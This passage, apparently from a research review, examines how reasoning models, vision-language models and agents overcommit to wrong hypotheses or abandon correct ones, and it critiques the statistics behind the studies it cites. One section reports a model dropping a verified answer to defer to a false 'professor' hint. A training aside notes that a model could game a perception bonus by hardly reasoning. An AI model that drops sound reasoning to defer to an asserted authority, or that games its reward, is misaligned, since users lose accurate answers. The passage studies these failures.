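*SmartSwitch* instead sends the model back to promising ideas it has abandoned. When the model writes a phrase such as "alternatively", a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning, rates the idea the model has just left. If the score is above 0.7, the software deletes the new text, returns to the end of the abandoned idea and adds a prompt to explore it thoroughly. It does this at most three times per problem.

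Reported accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 40.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 79.5% to 86.7% for QwQ-32B. The decoding penalty on switch words, which applies equally to good and bad switches, raised the smaller model's accuracy only to 31.3%.

But the results are very sensitive to the threshold. At 0.70, five models averaged 69.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 61.2% without intervention. At both 0.69 and 0.71, they averaged 56.0%. Moving the threshold by 0.01 should change only a few decisions, so it is hard to see why it would turn an eight-point gain into a five-point loss.

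Random variation is a more plausible explanation. The paper states that each accuracy is an average over 32 attempts per problem. But every accuracy reported for the method on AIME 2024 corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, which would be very unlikely for such averages. If the results come from single attempts at each problem, the standard error on the smallest model's 40% is about nine points, nearly as large as its gain. The researchers also compared thresholds on the same problems they used to report the improvement.

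A more believable result is that indiscriminate persistence doesn't help. When the software sent the smallest model back after every switch, up to the limit of three, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 20.0% to 18.9%. Three other reward models produced gains of between one and five points, compared with nearly 17 for the chosen one. Whatever its true size, the benefit seems to depend on identifying which ideas are worth revisiting. A separate reward model does this, so the experiment can't show that the original model would do better just by switching less.

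### What an abandoned idea leaves behind

An idea that a model has explicitly abandoned may still influence its later reasoning. Feng and colleagues tested this on wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, 80 from R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to mark where each abandoned branch began. They then had the model continue with the branch left in, replaced by a short summary, or removed, and sampled eight continuations for each version.

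| Model and branch | Branch kept | Replaced by a summary | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first abandoned branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| R1, last abandoned branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first abandoned branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last abandoned branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Removing a branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that abandoned attempts bias what follows, and that models don't fully "unsee" earlier mistakes. If so, a model can switch to a new hypothesis in its text while the old one still influences it. But some of the increase again comes from choosing failed traces, because removing a branch returns the model to an earlier point, where its chances of a correct answer were better.

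Accuracy was lower in all four rows when the failed branch was replaced by a summary than when it was removed, although a reasoner that learned from a failed attempt should do better when it knows what it has ruled out. Three of the differences are small, but for GPT-OSS-120B's first branch, the summary wiped out most of the benefit of removal. One possible reason is that some abandoned ideas were right. Claude marked branches that the model had given up, whether or not it had shown them to be wrong, and summarizing a good idea as a failure would steer the model away from it. In that case, indecision at one point in a trace would cause overcommitment later.

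### Steering against inertia

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, describe two kinds of inertia. With "inertia of motion", a model that has a good answer keeps rechecking it without changing it. With "inertia of direction", which is a form of overcommitment, the model follows a familiar template even though the question rules that template out. In their example, a player who knows a red card is coming must guess its colour, and the model starts calculating with a full deck of 52.

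Their method tracks how far the model's internal state $h_t$ moves at each token,

$$S_t = \frac{\lVert h_t - h_{t-1}\rVert}{\lVert h_{t-1}\rVert},$$

and looks for unusually large jumps. It then checks whether the latest movement reverses the one before. If so, and the state resembles one recorded at an earlier reversal, the software inserts a sentence telling the model that its thinking is looping. If the state is new, the inserted sentence acknowledges a change of direction and prompts the model to check it against the problem.

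The method improved accuracy on most tests. On mathematics problems with unusual conditions, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 rose from 48.1% to 54.6%, averaged over five runs. Stopping at a jump when the model was confident cut accuracy to 33.1%, so confidence at those moments was a poor sign that the model was ready to answer.

When Lee and colleagues swapped the sentences, so that each kind of inertia got the one meant for the other, accuracy was still 53.9%. Most of the benefit apparently came from a prompt to reconsider, whichever problem the software had detected. It is also unclear whether a reversal in the activations reflects a reversal in the reasoning. Even when states are completely unrelated, each change from one to the next points partly opposite to the change before it, with an average cosine of about −0.5. Inserting the same sentences at random places would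 show whether the timing matters.

### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Researchers can also change how long a model reasons. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, they tell the model that someone has an apple and an orange, add an irrelevant probability or piece of code, and ask for the number of fruits, which is always two.

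Claude Opus 4, a model from mid-2025, was almost always right with little or no reasoning. As its reasoning grew longer, accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on questions with irrelevant numbers, and to about 80% on those with irrelevant code. In the traces, models got distracted, considered the simple answer, then went back to the distraction. They showed indecision by dropping the right hypothesis without good reason, and overcommitment by fixing on a wrong one.

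OpenAI's o3 was less affected by these distractions but did poorly when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle. In one version, the model is told the odds that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there are. o3's accuracy rose when added distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise. Gema and colleagues first called this overfitting to the framing of the problem, and in the journal version they describe it more cautiously as a tendency to apply memorised solutions. Claude Opus 4 and R1 also tried to apply complex solutions to the disguised questions, so the difference between companies' models is one of degree.

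A third task asked the models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time predicts grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, the correlation between study time and its predictions fell from 0.43 to 0.22, and the model gave more weight to factors such as sleep and stress. When the prompt included 16 examples with grades, this correlation stayed above 0.8 at every reasoning length. Longer reasoning seems to have done harm mainly when the model had no outside evidence to check its ideas against.

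On logic puzzles, the longest traces looked more like indecision. Models tried one arrangement after another and second-guessed their deductions, while the shortest traces worked through the clues systematically. But this comparison ranks five attempts at each puzzle by length, with the model choosing how long to reason, so an attempt may be long because it went wrong early. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, the results on these puzzles were mixed. The same caution applies to R1's steepest fall on the fruit questions, from 70% to 30% with five distractors, which appeared only when the model chose its own length. Claude Opus 4's decline on those questions appeared under both methods, so it is better evidence that extra reasoning caused the errors.

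Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Their tasks show that longer reasoning can lead a model to abandon an answer it already has, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Whether parallel attempts escape

If a wrong beginning restricts everything after it, several separate beginnings should help. Wen and colleagues found that, for the same total number of tokens, a majority vote over several attempts beat one long attempt. They then trained models to write several reasoning paths separately and combine them into one answer. With eight paths, average accuracy rose by 12.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 7.5% for a larger one. The advantage over a majority vote was only 4.3% and 2.0%, so most of the improvement came from making several attempts.

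Separate attempts don't help if they tend to make the same mistake. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. In a vote among 64 attempts, the common wrong answer will beat the right one about 96% of the time, even if no attempt is locked in by its own text.

Training can make parallel reasoning paths more alike. In *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined 1,156 places where a model trained by reinforcement learning had split its reasoning into two paths. GPT-5-mini gave 61.8% of the pairs a similarity score of at least 0.9. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training favoured the most reliable approach and gave no credit for trying a different one.

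Paths can also branch too late. In one example, the model had to count the complex numbers satisfying $z^5 = \bar z$. Before the paths split, it changed the condition $6\theta = 2\pi k$ to $7\theta = 2\pi k$, which gives eight solutions instead of seven. Both paths inherited this error and reached eight, so they appeared to confirm each other. Wen and colleagues' paths avoid this problem because they begin before any reasoning.

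To make the paths differ, Qian and colleagues added a small reward whenever the paths began with different tokens. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that small, apparently irrelevant changes to a model's opening could switch it between straightforward reasoning and reasoning with backtracking, with large effects on accuracy. But paths that open with different words can still follow the same plan.

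The reward raised average accuracy across the mathematics tests from 49.3% to 51.3%. With 256 complete attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, the model trained with the reward solved 57.0% of the problems at least once, compared with 50.9% for parallel training without the reward and 56.0% for ordinary training, with one path per attempt. On this measure, the reward mostly restored the variety lost in parallel training.

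## Reasoning about images

In a mathematics word problem, the evidence and the reasoning are both text, so it is hard to change one without disturbing the other. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, make it easier to separate the two. The image stays the same throughout the trace. Researchers can keep the trace fixed while they blank, blur or replace the image, and measure how much the answer still depends on it. This tests overcommitment fairly directly, because the evidence that should overturn a wrong hypothesis is still part of the input.

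These models also get limited evidence from an image. They typically convert it once into a fixed set of tokens, and all later reasoning draws on those tokens. A person who can't read a small label can lean closer, but a model that writes "let me look at the diagram again" consults the same tokens each time, unless it has a tool for zooming in and has learned to keep searching.

### When a misreading sticks

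Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tested 18 models on multiple-choice questions about diagrams and other pictures. The models reasoned in at most five short steps, and after each step the researchers computed the probability of every answer letter. When a model ended with a wrong answer, the probability of the right answer fell early, while the option the model eventually chose stayed likely or became more so. The researchers call this "answer inertia".

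In one example, two lines cross, angle 1 is 50°, and the task is to find angle 2. The diagram shows that the angles are opposite each other, so angle 2 is also 50°. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model treats them as adjacent angles on a straight line, subtracts 50 from 180 and answers 130°. It checks its result against the list of options but never checks which angles the diagram marks. When forced to answer before any reasoning, the same model gave 50°. Its answer changed to 130° after the first reasoning step, which only restated the question, and stayed there. The trace illustrates early commitment, but it also begins with the loss of a correct answer, though that answer may have been a lucky guess.

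Examples like this one are the basis for the claim that models elaborate on early misreadings instead of revisiting them. The researchers also measured when each answer settled, this time with no limit on the number of steps. Step 0 is the answer before any reasoning.

| Model (8B) | Average step, right answers | Average step, wrong answers | Median, right | Median, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, instruction-tuned | 1.30 | 1.94 | 0 | 1 |
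| Qwen3-VL, thinking | 4.78 | 2.90 | 6 | 1 |

The instruction-tuned version, which has no dedicated training for long reasoning, settles on an answer almost at once. The thinking version takes longer, but mainly when it is right. Half of its wrong answers had settled by the first step. This is consistent with overcommitment and reverses the usual pattern in text, where early commitment tends to accompany accuracy. The reversal may not be general, because in the thinking version of InternVL3.5, another open model, wrong answers settled slightly later than right ones, at step 2.31 compared with 2.00.

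These models also sometimes change their first answers. The next table is calculated from the paper's counts for the two Qwen models on 436 geometry problems. Each problem has one version with the full text and another with everything drawn into the image.

| Model and version | Right before reasoning | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, full text | 62% | 59% | 11% |
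| Instruction-tuned, image only | 35% | 52% | 31% |
| Thinking, full text | 29% | 60% | 4% |
| Thinking, image only | 25% | 49% | 15% |

In every row, reasoning corrected at least about half of the wrong first answers. But the thinking model's first answers were barely more accurate than guesses among four options, and it is easier to replace a guess than to give up a hypothesis.

Both models fix fewer wrong answers and lose more right ones when the problem moves into the image. If they had only become more or less willing to switch answers, one of these rates should have improved as the other got worse. Sensitivity, the signal-detection measure from the section on formal models, falls from about 2.0 to 1.0 for the thinking model and from about 1.4 to 0.5 for the other. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, especially in the image-only version, so the true decline may be smaller.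 Still, the models seem to get worse at telling which answers need changing when the problem is harder to read.

### Swapping the image under a fixed trace

*The Image Still Has a Say* tests whether the picture still supports the right answer after the trace has gone wrong. The researchers collected multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered incorrectly, cut each trace at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its length, and scored all the options at each cut. In 33.8% of these errors (the third mentioned earlier), the wrong option had taken its lasting lead by the halfway point. In the rest, it did so later, so only a minority of this model's mistakes involved early commitment.

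The researchers then replaced the image with a blank one, a blurred one and an unrelated one, keeping the question and the partial trace. The *visual lift* of an option *o* is the probability it loses on average:

$$V(o) = P(o; I) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\tilde I} P(o; \tilde I)$$

Here *I* is the original image and $\tilde I$ ranges over the three replacements. Suppose an option has a probability of 0.30 with the original image and 0.22, 0.27 and 0.23 with the replacements, which average 0.24. Its lift is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06, the part of its probability that depends on the original image.

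During the failed traces, the average lift of the right option rose from 0.036 to 0.074, while that of the wrong option fell from 0.026 to 0.015. The wrong option still led at the end, even though the picture was contributing about five times as much to the right one.

The lift can fall even when the picture doesn't contradict the wrong option. Once a trace has stated that the plant is on the left, the text supplies what the image supplied at the start, so removing the image changes less. Individual cases also vary a good deal around the averages. On a related measure taken from the model's internal states, the image supported the right option more strongly than the chosen one in 61.3% of errors, but not in the other 38.7%. This figure is separate from the 33.8% of errors that were settled early, so the two don't show how many errors were both settled early and contrary to the visible evidence.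 If the two conditions were unrelated, about a fifth of errors would meet both.

### Repairing only the last line

If the evidence is still available when the model answers, giving it more weight at that moment should rescue some answers. When a model writes a token, it assigns each earlier token an attention weight, which governs how much that token contributes, and the weights sum to one. The repair method in *The Image Still Has a Say* keeps the trace exactly as written and reruns only the answer line. As it does so, it moves attention away from the text that mentions the chosen option and from the last sentence of reasoning. The attention goes to the quarter of the image patches that best match the question, after a penalty for patches that most of the text attends to anyway. If the selected text holds a share *M* of the attention, the amount moved is

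$$m = \min(0.6\,M,\; 0.20).$$

With *M* at 0.25, the method moves 0.15. With *M* at 0.50, it moves the maximum of 0.20.

One question in the study asks where a plant is from the viewpoint of a person sitting in the scene. The trace correctly places the plant to the left of some bricks from the camera's viewpoint, repeats the word "left", and ends with the answer front-left. Shifting attention to the image patches that show the plant, the bricks and the person corrects the answer without changing the earlier reasoning.

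Across six models and five tests, the method raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it corrected 7% to 18% of wrong answers, depending on the test, and made 1% to 3% of right answers wrong. The full method gained 3.2 points on a set of problems where asking the same model to answer again from the same trace gained only 0.4, as did moving the attention to random patches. The researchers appear to have also chosen their settings on those problems, which would inflate the full method's gain, but the gap is large.

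This is stronger evidence than the lift figures, because the researchers changed only the balance between text and picture. Some wrong answers persist because the model gives its own words more weight than the image. But at least four in five of that model's errors stayed wrong after this change, and those could come from a faulty inference or a detail that the image tokens never captured.

### Looking again without seeing better

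Poor evidence can also keep a model from finishing. In *You Only Think Once*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen3.5 models the 3,040 problems of MathVision, a test of mathematics with diagrams, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens each. In the 2-billion-parameter model, 31.8% of traces reached the limit in what they call "unresolved self-correction", and another 3.7% repeated the same passage word for word. Larger models finished far more often.

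| Qwen3.5 model | Traces that finished | Finished traces that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 46.1% | 30.4% |
| 2B | 64.5% | 62.2% |
| 4B | about 90% | 76.3% |

The figure of 90% follows from dividing the 4B model's overall accuracy by its accuracy on finished traces.

To measure the effect of images, the researchers used 788 geometry problems that exist in several versions with the same underlying mathematics. The 2B model failed to finish 3.9% of the problems when they were given entirely as text and 13.6% when they were given entirely as images. For the 4B model, the figures were 0.6% and 2.2%. In the stalled traces, the models kept returning to crowded labels, small right-angle marks and fine grid lines. Looking again gave them no more visual detail because the image tokens stayed the same.

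It is less clear that this is indecision. The 31.8% and the 3.7% add up to all the unfinished traces, so "self-correction" apparently covers every trace that ran out of tokens without repeating itself verbatim. The model may have kept returning to the same reading of a label, as models mostly did with their answers to Cheng and colleagues' text problems.

Few of the unfinished traces seem to have contained a right answer. When the researchers forced the smallest model to answer at the token limit, its overall accuracy rose from 14.0% to 22.8%, so only about 16% of its unfinished traces gave the right answer. Raising the limit to 80,000 tokens let most unfinished traces reach a conclusion, but under a quarter of those conclusions were right. This low accuracy looks more like a result of missing information than of a habit of dropping good ideas. The unfinished problems were also probably harder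 than average, so these models would have failed some of them even with a perfect view of the diagram.

Tan and colleagues address the problem by having the model generate up to four short answers first. A small classifier reads the model's activations and weights each answer by how likely it is to be right. The model starts one long trace only if no answer gathers enough support. A second classifier checks that trace every 1,024 tokens and stops it if failure looks likely, after which the model generates more short answers. Accuracy for the 2B model rose from 40.1% with ordinary long reasoning to 57.3%. Most of that gain came from the short answers, since the method reached 55.4% with no long trace. About 10% of the 2B model's abandoned traces would have reached the right answer.

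Short answers have a different weakness. According to Tan and colleagues, when a model misreads a label or an angle at the start, the later steps follow consistently from the mistake, and the model assigns its own words high probabilities throughout. Weighting the votes by those probabilities improved on a plain majority by at most 0.6 points. The classifier that used the activations did much better, and replacing it with equal votes lowered the 2B model's score by 4.8 points. The activations apparently contain some sign of a doubtful reading that is missing from the wording.

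The same model may therefore confidently keep a misreading of an image when it answers briefly but question it endlessly when it reasons at length. In the calculation in the section on formal models, which failure occurred also depended on when the reasoner stopped. Confirming this for images would require tracking the same misreadings through both short and long answers.

### Right answers lost to a second look

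Re-examining an image can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. One model in the study by Caldarella and colleagues correctly counts six missing bricks in a picture of a wall. It then continues reasoning, wrongly states that two bricks are missing on the right side, and changes its total to five. The arithmetic is correct, so the error comes from the made-up observation.

The researchers tested five vision-language models on six sets of questions and counted negative flips, in which a model reaches a right answer but ends with a wrong one. The rate ranged from 3.9% of questions for one model on simple science diagrams to more than 20% for another on MathVision. A judge model then compared the last point at which each trace was right with its wrong ending. Models often abandoned a right answer for reasons unrelated to the image. Faulty logic accounted for 71% of one model's negative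 flips on the geometry problems, although misread images accounted for 74% of another's on MathVision.

Some of these flips may be due to chance, since a model that switches among four options will sometimes land on the right one without having worked it out. Caldarella and colleagues respond that lucky hits should be rarer on questions without options, yet models lost 24% of their right answers on those questions, compared with 11% on multiple-choice questions. The argument is reasonable, but the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty and in how long the reasoning must be.

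Negative flips were just as common on text-only questions, where two models lost right answers on 20% to 22% of a graduate-level science test and 33% of AIME 2025. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because text-only traces were several times longer and gave the models more chances to drift. Still, losing track of an image can't be the only reason models abandon right answers.

### When text and image disagree

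A misleading trace is a text that conflicts with the image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, studied such conflicts with texts they had written themselves. In one case, the image shows a red square and the text states that the square has the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings, which are blue. The researchers made the image harder by shrinking or partly covering the square, and the text harder by making it less direct. They then measured the entropy of the model's answer from the text alone, $H_t$, and from the image alone, $H_v$, and combined them:

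$$\Delta H = \frac{2(H_t - H_v)}{H_t + H_v}$$

A negative Δ*H* means that the model is less uncertain about the text than about the image. In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as Δ*H* rose. The models differed in their balance point, the value at which they followed text and image equally often. Qwen models still followed the image when they were somewhat less uncertain about the text, while LLaVA models, an older open family, were neutral or favoured the text. A model's response to a conflict thus depends on at least its uncertainty about each source and a standing preference between them. Either could make a misreading hard to correct, and counting wrong answers would not show which was responsible.

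The researchers also report that models "vacillate" near the balance point. They checked which answer was leading at each layer of the network as it computed a single answer token. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the leading answer switched between red and blue 1.43 times on average in ambiguous cases and 0.71 times in clear ones. These switches happen before the model has written anything. They show that some conflicts stay unresolved until late in the computation, but they can't show that a model will go back and forth between hypotheses when it reasons in writing.

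Sánchez Villegas and colleagues added false hints to geometry problems that were contained entirely in the image and that the models usually solved. In one trace, a 32-billion-parameter thinking model calculates a length of 2√3, confirms it by a second method, notes that a professor is said to favour a different option, and then gives the professor's answer, although it has found no fault in its calculation and nothing new in the diagram. The model dropped a correct hypothesis without good reason, but deference to authority explains this better than a tendency to wander.

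The researchers then had another model read the traces and judge whether each answer came from the image or from the text. It did worse on traces from thinking models than on those from instruction-tuned ones. The thinking models' longer traces included the hint in what looked like ordinary geometric reasoning, whereas in a short trace the model might calculate 55°, fail to find it among the options and pick the hinted answer. Frequent references to a diagram are therefore weak evidence that the answer came from the diagram.

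### Does fading attention cause both failures?

Both failures could occur if a model comes to rely more on its own text than on the image as it reasons. It would then struggle to correct an early misreading and could easily abandon a correct one. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, call this "visual forgetting". They forced three 7-billion-parameter models to answer at punctuation marks throughout their reasoning. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off, and on two visually demanding tests it ended more than two points below its peak. GPT-5 classed 55% of one model's errors as perception errors and 33% as logic errors. In more than half of the perception errors, the model would have answered correctly if stopped at some earlier point, although this count includes lucky answers.

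In an example trace, the share of attention on the image fell almost to zero as the reasoning went on. Some decline is unavoidable, because the weights sum to one and the text keeps growing. Suppose an image takes up 1,000 tokens and the question 100. If the model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the image would get 91% at the start and 20% after 4,000 tokens of reasoning, even though each image token still got as much attention as any other token. A falling share alone therefore doesn't show that the model is neglecting the image.

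Interventions provide better evidence. Tian and colleagues reinserted the image at four points in the trace, or inserted a sentence such as "I have to look back". Both sharply increased attention to the image and reduced the late loss of accuracy. Repeating the image worked better, with final accuracy about 1.5 points above ordinary reasoning. Part of the gain may come from the interruption itself, since Lee and colleagues found that prompts to reconsider helped a text-only model almost as much when they did not match its supposed fault. Inserting an unrelated image at the same points would separate the effect of the interruption from that of seeing the image again.

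Several findings suggest that fading attention is not the whole explanation. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, the image contributed more to the right option as the failed traces went on. That study used a different model, but it suggests that an image can keep influencing the answer even as attention to it fades. The unfinished traces in *You Only Think Once* are also hard to explain as forgetting, because the models kept going back to the diagram. The 4B model nearly always finished, even though its share of attention on the image should shrink with length much as the 2B model's does.

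A model may perceive an image poorly from the start, or its attention to the image may fade as the trace grows. Repeating the image can restore evidence that the text has crowded out, but it supplies the same tokens as before and can't make a blurred label legible. Fading attention would make the model more likely to settle on whatever conclusion is already in the trace. Poor perception leaves two readings about equally plausible, and the model may then settle on either or neither. The image studies therefore suggest uncertain perception as a plausible common source of overcommitment and indecision, while fading attention explains overcommitment and the loss of correct answers better than it explains traces that never end.

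Tian and colleagues also tried to remove the cause through training. Their method, vision-anchored policy optimization (VAPO), adds a test of perception to ordinary reinforcement learning. GPT-5 first writes true and false statements about each training image without seeing the question. During training, the software cuts the model's trace at 20 random points and has the model judge one statement at each. If $s_k$ is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one, $a_k$ is the position of the cut and *T* the length of the trace, the perception reward is

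$$R_{\text{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{1.5\,a_k/T}.$$

A judgement at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start, because perception tends to get worse later. The model receives a tenth of this reward on top of the usual one, but only if its final answer is right. Without that condition, it could earn the bonus by hardly reasoning.

The resulting 7B model averaged 51.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 49.1% for the best earlier open model of its size. On four general tests, it averaged 63.1%, compared with 59.9%. The earlier models were trained differently, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the new reward. In a fairer comparison that varied only the number of statements, accuracy rose as the number increased from zero, which is ordinary reinforcement learning, and levelled off at around 20. The trained model's accuracy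 also kept rising to the end of its traces, while the baseline's dropped in the later steps.

This supports the view that late errors come partly from losing track of the image, and that training can reduce them. It is still unclear whether training reduces overcommitment, indecision or both. A model that can still verify a label late in its reasoning might use that ability to drop a misreading or to keep a correct reading, and either would raise overall accuracy. Counting the wrong answers fixed and the right answers lost, with and without the perception reward, would show whether the reward reduced both failures or reduced one while worsening the other.

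## What agents' records show

An agent can get new evidence by acting, because the environment's response becomes part of its next input. It can therefore test a hypothesis instead of only reasoning about it, whereas a vision-language model that rechecks a diagram gets the same tokens again. Researchers also get a dated record of what the agent had seen when it kept or dropped an idea. Since overcommitment and indecision are both defined by reference to evidence, such records should make them easier to tell apart.

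*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces four environments whose rules the agent must discover. In one, the agent has to switch on every light in a network. Each light responds only when a hidden condition on other lights holds, and otherwise the agent gets a generic failure message. In the paper's example, light 3 responds only if light 2 is on and light 1 is off. The agent turns on light 2, then light 3, and wrongly concludes that only light 2 matters. What it has seen fits eight of the 16 rules that could in principle link light 3 to the other two. Turning on light 1 and trying light 3 again would expose the mistake.

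Acting also has consequences that writing does not. A model working on a mathematics problem loses only a few tokens when it drops an idea. In another of these environments, the agent must get a software project to run, and installing one package may upgrade or remove others, so returning to an earlier plan doesn't restore the earlier state. In a third, the agent runs a power grid. Three consecutive days of unmet demand or overspending end the run, and large changes from one day to the next lower the stability score. Under these conditions, keeping a mediocre plan may be the right choice, and an auditor would learn little about indecision by counting changes of plan.

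### Forty-seven failures read by hand

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Google's model from late 2025, did best on the lights, succeeding in 44% of attempts, compared with 82% for people. When the prompt stated the hidden rules, it succeeded every time, so its difficulty there was finding the rules. On the power grid, its success rate fell from 30% to 17% when the prompt stated the rules.

Xu and colleagues read 47 of this model's failed runs and sorted them into overlapping categories.

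| Category | Runs (of 47) |
|---|---|
| Settled early on a poor strategy without systematic tests | 38 |
| Gathered the relevant evidence but failed to use it later | 27 |
| Repeated invalid actions despite error messages | 13 |
| Could not form a plan | 2 |

The first category looks like overcommitment, but at least 18 of those 38 runs must also belong to the second. An agent that has lost track of a failed test is not resisting the result in the same way as one that still has it in view. The set-up may have contributed, because the prompts kept the agent's past actions and their results but left out its earlier reasoning, so the agent had to work out its hypothesis again from the log at every step. An agent that acted on the same wrong rule for a hundred steps was probably drawing the same wrong conclusion repeatedly from the same record. Chen and colleagues suggest that the wording of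 a first mistake keeps a model committed to it within a single trace, but that wasn't the cause here, because the prompts left that wording out.

The heading for the first category, "exploration limitations", is also broad, so the 38 runs can't all count as overcommitment. Xu and colleagues separately examined 16 light puzzles that Gemini solved on some attempts and failed on others. They attributed most of the difference to "unstable exploration", which they put under the same heading. The light 3 example comes from this group. Jumping to a rule after one success is a hasty commitment, but "unstable" could also describe an agent that tries things in no particular order.

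The 13 runs with repeated invalid actions seem to be clearer cases. A failed attempt to switch a light changes none of the lights, and the rules stay the same throughout a run, so repeating the action on the next step must fail. Trying it again after another light has changed may be sensible. Models that spent more of their time in such loops succeeded less often, though weaker models may simply be more likely both to repeat invalid actions and to fail.

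Even a log that shows an agent only repeating one action doesn't prove that the agent still expects the action to work. An agent that can't think of anything else to try could leave the same log.

### Locking in and stopping early

In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also asked agents to discover hidden rules, but required them to write down the rules at the end. In one task, the agent moves around a grid of letters, each with its own effect on the score. Landing on an A adds two points if the step number is divisible by three and otherwise subtracts one. An agent that lands on A at three random steps has a 30% chance of losing a point all three times. It could then reasonably conclude that A always subtracts a point, although the average effect is zero.

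The researchers concluded from reading such runs that agents suffer from "in-context locking", in which an agent becomes fixed on its first patterns or assumptions and then explores only a narrow range of familiar actions. To support this, they plotted the median entropy of the tokens written by GLM-4.5, an open model. In all three tasks, it fell steadily through the runs and rose near the end. They attribute the rise to uncertainty about the final answer.

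Falling entropy is weak evidence of locking. GLM-4.5 averaged only about 7 points out of 100 on the letter grid even at its best step limit, so its entropy can't have fallen mainly because it had correctly worked out the rules. But a long run also contains many tool calls in the same format, and these could have become easier for the model to predict while its ideas about the rules kept changing. To show locking, the researchers would need to find that entropy fell further in runs where the agent ignored contrary results.

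An intervention by Luo and colleagues provides a little more support. When a run approached the limit of what the model could read, the software deleted the whole history except the opening instructions and told the agent to consult its notes. The researchers report that this worked better than allowing more steps. Deleting the history would help an agent that was stuck on its earlier approach, but it would also help one overwhelmed by too much text, which is the explanation they prefer. A wrong idea could also remain in the notes after the deletion.

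Agents also stopped too soon. In a task with five hidden rules for transforming sequences of letters, the researchers first required 50 experiments and then let the agents decide when to submit.

| Model | Tool calls, 50 experiments required | Tool calls, free to stop |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 54 | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | 67 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 23 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99 | 25 |

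The calls include note-taking and calculations, so the agents ran fewer than half the required number of experiments when they could choose. Some rules depend on the step number or on earlier sequences, which makes them hard to identify from so few trials.

Stopping early did not always lower the score. Qwen3-235B lost 6.4 points on this task, but DeepSeek-V3 improved slightly on a genetics task while cutting its tool calls from 71 to 12. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about four points on the same genetics task when free to stop. Luo and colleagues suggest that the fixed limit had been too tight for it, but its tool calls fell from 69 to 33, so longer exploration probably doesn't explain the gain.

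Qwen3-235B's loss would fit the pattern in the section on formal models, where a reasoner that overweighted evidence did worse when it could stop as soon as it was confident. Luo and colleagues mention overconfidence and giving up as possible causes. An overconfident agent submits a wrong account because it believes the account is right, while an agent that gives up submits whatever it has. Only the overconfident agent is overcommitted, and the number of tool calls isn't enough to tell which kind Qwen3-235B was.

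Another of their experiments has the same ambiguity. They varied the number of rules (letters with hidden effects) from one to five and let GLM-4.5 explore without a limit. Its score fell from 34% of the available points to 6%, which they take as evidence that long tasks are the main difficulty. But the available points rise with the number of rules. GLM-4.5 earned almost exactly the same total with two, three, four or five rules, a little over a quarter of the points available for one rule. It made about twice as many tool calls with five rules as with one, then submitted with nearly everything undiscovered.

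### Anchoring and its opposites in cloud faults

The cloud study introduced earlier, *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, is the only one of these audits with separate labels for too little and too much deliberation. The agent receives alerts from a failing cloud system and must name the three most likely causes. Its tools let it inspect the system but not change it. The study tested six open models, from 3 to 104 billion parameters, using up to three methods. In a single pass, the model sees everything at once and answers. In the ReAct method, it alternates reasoning with tool calls. In Plan-and-Execute, it writes a plan first, then carries it out and revises it.

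People developed the 16 failure labels from 170 outputs, but GPT-5 applied them to 3,073 traces. Two of the researchers checked 30 of these traces. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, a thesis on the same data, Riddell (2026) reports how often each label occurred.

| Label | Single pass | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |
| Failure to update a contradicted claim | 0.1% | 4.7% | 12.7% |
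| Repetition without progress | 0.0% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Excessive speculation | 0.3% | 22.2% | 20.9% |

The low figures in the single-pass column don't show that agents reason worse. Repetition here means repetition from one turn to the next, and a single pass has only one turn. A failure to update requires contrary evidence that arrives later, usually from a tool.

Failure to update is the closest match to overcommitment as defined here, and it is the rarest of the four labels in both agent methods. Anchoring is more common, but its marking rule covers agents that announce several checks, carry out one and drop the rest without good reason, as well as agents that search too narrowly. In the guide's example, an agent plans to examine three components and looks at only one. Dropping checks in this way could just as well be a sign of indecision.

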